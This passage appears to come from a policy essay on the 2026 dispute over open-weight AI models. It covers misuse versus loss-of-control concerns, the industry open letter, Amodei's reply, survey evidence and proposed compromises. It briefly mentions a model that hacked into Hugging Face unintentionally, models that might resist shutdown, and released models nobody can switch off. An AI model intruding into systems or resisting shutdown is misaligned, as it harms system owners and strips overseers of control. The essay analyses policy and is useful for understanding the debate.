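Others think the fear of takeover is the distraction. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, claims no special knowledge of AI. Its two authors have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe, and have learned that new risks usually look a lot like old ones and that the useful measures are less sweeping than the people predicting catastrophe suggest. They give little credence to the idea that AI will act on motives of its own, but they take seriously the harm that governments and criminals could do with it, since software does not have to be autonomous or self-aware to cause terrible damage.

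*It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026) applies a similar view to law. Sam Raus points out that there is no agreed way to tell when superintelligence has arrived, so a ban would rest on "flimsy metrics". If an AI system commits fraud or breaks into a network, he argues, the government should enforce existing laws and fill any gaps with narrow rules. He thinks people alarmed by the Hugging Face intrusion should help businesses get the best defensive tools, and that talk of shutdowns crowds out discussion of how to do that.

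The record of misuse mostly supports them. The spies, extortion gangs and makers of abuse images all had familiar motives, and familiar fixes would have stopped many of the intrusions. The Hugging Face intrusion fits less well, because nobody wanted it to happen. Breakthrough Journal's own point that software needn't be self-aware to do terrible damage applies to that intrusion too.

Enforcing existing law also requires someone to hold responsible. Artzi says it is valuable to have a liable party when a model hacks into a system, and notes that Hugging Face had one in OpenAI and asked it for $100 million in support for its platform. Someone harmed by an anonymous user of a downloaded model has no such party to turn to. Raus opposes bans on both open-source models and superintelligence, but enforcing the law after the harm works worst for open models, because investigators may never find out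 who ran them.

### Restriction as the greater danger

The largest group in the dispute is companies that want governments to leave open weights alone. Many of them came together in July 2026, after Kimi K3 proved close to the best American models. The US government was already considering restrictions on Chinese developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it could sanction them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies shared a position against open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that scrutiny of open models could lead to regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors.

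Two days later, Nvidia's head Jensen Huang shared an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted 25 companies among its signatories that day. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after people noticed their absence. A later version lists more than 250 companies and organisations, including CrowdStrike, which reported the Vapor Panda campaign three months later.

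The letter accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues against prohibition because attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. Closed models can fail or be breached in ways outsiders can't detect, and if everyone relies on a few of them, one failure affects everyone. Open models let many people look for faults, and competition spreads the gains from AI more widely. The letter asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared training data and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions. It also defends distillation as a normal technique, while accepting targeted measures against unlawful copying.

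The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that, at the moment, government restrictions on open models would pose a greater risk to innovation and liberty than the models pose to security.

The letter's argument is much stronger for hacking than for biology, where an open model can't carry out physical defenses such as vaccination. The letter also doesn't address the possibility that AI systems could escape human control. It gives readers who worry about that reasons to distrust closed companies, but no guidance on what to do about a published model that nobody can switch off.

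Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent company not to sign. In his answer, which Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei agrees that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He calls models without dangerous abilities a "public good" and writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban.

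Amodei then separates two dangers. His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than America's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Open weights are irrelevant to this danger, because the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services. His secondary fear combines misuse with serious alignment problems. Open models may be riskier here because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce this risk, since terrorists and criminals are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses.

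He proposes three measures:

- Keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China, and crack down on smuggling. This limits how strong Chinese models can become.
- Stop industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, covering hacking, biology and alignment.

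Amodei disagrees with the letter about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where an attack could be quick but defence would take years. He would settle such questions by testing models before release.

Amodei's answer shows that asking whether there is one problem or two is too simple. He treats misuse and misalignment as one problem because the same tests could detect both, and the global balance of power as another because he thinks publishing model weights hardly affects it. The second reason is doubtful, since a dictator who can't train a frontier model could still download one.

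In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls the company's statement ambiguous, because it supports open models without dangerous abilities while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei does not say what should happen to an open model that fails a test. If its developer is not allowed to release it, the tests could eventually amount to a ban on frontier open weights, even if nobody intends one.

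Both sides have money at stake. Artzi, who teaches at Cornell and works for Google DeepMind, thinks self-interest has kept the debate shallow. Open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia gains if many companies train and run models and none becomes strong enough to make its own chips. Academics, he admits, need open models for their research. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't make the claims false. Artzi also asks who will pay to train the models, which the letter doesn't address.

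### Do the concerns compete for attention?

People on different sides complain that the wrong danger gets all the attention. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) quotes experts who objected to "so much attention flooded onto x-risk", and Raus made a similar complaint three years later. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), Simon Hedlin complains instead that politicians and companies were all discussing AI safety in September 2026, yet paid surprisingly little attention to what the government should do about open-weight models. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

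Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of the complaint in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans beforehand so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks concerned them.

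Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms, such as biased decisions, than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. If worry were a fixed quantity, their worry about immediate harms should have fallen.

These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, but they concern what people feel shortly after reading headlines. A voter can worry about two things at once, but a committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend that month on DNA screening. Newspapers and research funders face similar limits. The experiments also did not ask specifically about misuse of open-weight models.

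In 2026, four days after the open-weights letter, which OpenAI had signed, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement on the speed of AI development. Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so people at OpenAI took up both subjects within days. Congress had done little about either by late September. This suggests that a lack of agreement was holding up legislation more than a lack of attention, though a few months in one country can't settle the question.

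Hostility between groups may do more damage than competition for attention. Open source is a large part of the history of software, and its supporters have a lot of influence in technology companies. In *Thoughts on open source AI* (2023), Sam Marks feared that a fight with them would make consensus on AI safety much harder, and that it could become far worse than the existing division between people who study discrimination by AI and people who study extinction risk from it. He had noticed that AI safety had trouble attracting interest at MIT, and guessed that this was because open-source ideas are strong there. He blamed some of the hostility on his own side, for fixating on open models and making sloppy arguments about them.

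Misunderstanding adds to the disagreement. People in AI safety complain that outsiders think they are terrified of today's open models, when most of them are worried about much stronger future ones. Outsiders find the supposed fear ridiculous and stop listening. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that in 2026 some supporters of open weights suspected the AI safety community of leading the campaign for a ban. He denies this but considers it a reasonable guess, because a community that may want to pause AI development would have trouble pausing models that nobody controls.

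### Attempts at common ground

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argue in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) that people with near-term concerns about AI and people with long-term ones can cooperate without settling their differences. They borrow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people agree on what to do but disagree about why. For example, two people can both vote to fund testing of new models, one because a terrorist could misuse them and the other because a model might resist being shut down.

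Such an agreement lasts only while both reasons support the same action. Suppose the testers find that a model behaves well but gives excellent advice on growing viruses. The person worried about terrorism will want to keep its weights private, while the other may see little reason to object to their release. The two have to decide in advance what happens in such a case, which brings back the disagreement they meant to avoid.

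Marks proposes rules of the form "if there is evidence of this danger, then this policy applies", which, like his disclosure rule, are meant to suit people who disagree about the future. He thinks there is a good chance that concrete evidence will exist by the time open models are dangerous, perhaps because closed models of similar ability will already have caused trouble. The two sides would then only have to agree on what counts as evidence. Even that is difficult, since Anthropic treated its tests of GLM-5.3 as a serious warning about open models, while Z.ai had already judged the model fit to publish.

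Amodei thinks there is close to a consensus in favour of mandatory tests for the most capable models, open and closed. Eight days after his statement, the White House exempted Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary programme, so any consensus was limited. He also argues that tests would have to be global, and hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, because it would suffer from a pandemic too.

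The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a bargain instead. The leading American companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. Congress would grant it on condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. These releases would give everyone else American alternatives to Qwen and DeepSeek.

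This gives both sides something they want, which makes it more promising than an appeal to shared values. It depends on some models being both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe to publish. The Manhattan Institute argues that such models exist but admits that the range may be narrow. That range could disappear if Chinese developers published a model too dangerous for the evaluators to approve, because an American model would then be either unsafe or uncompetitive.

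### The factual question behind each position

Each position depends on a question that evidence could in principle answer, although some of the answers might come too late to be useful.

| Holder | One problem or two? | Factual question |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | One, because small harms can add up to a collapse | Does damage from AI build up faster than institutions can repair it? |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | One, once open models are strong enough | Could governments and developers stop publication quickly when a model is too dangerous? |
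| danielms | Two, with frontier development more urgent | Will closed systems become impossible to contain before open models can cause a catastrophe? |
| Gold | Linked, because publication could slow the frontier | Would companies that must publish what they sell do less frontier research, or just keep their best models internal? |
| Breakthrough Journal and Raus | Two, with takeover a distraction | Can AI systems cause a catastrophe that no person intended? |
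| Signatories of the July letter | They address misuse and leave out loss of control | Do open models help defenders more than attackers, in biology as well as in hacking? |
| Amodei | One for misuse and misalignment, with authoritarian power separate | Can tests before release find dangers that appear only after other people modify a model? |
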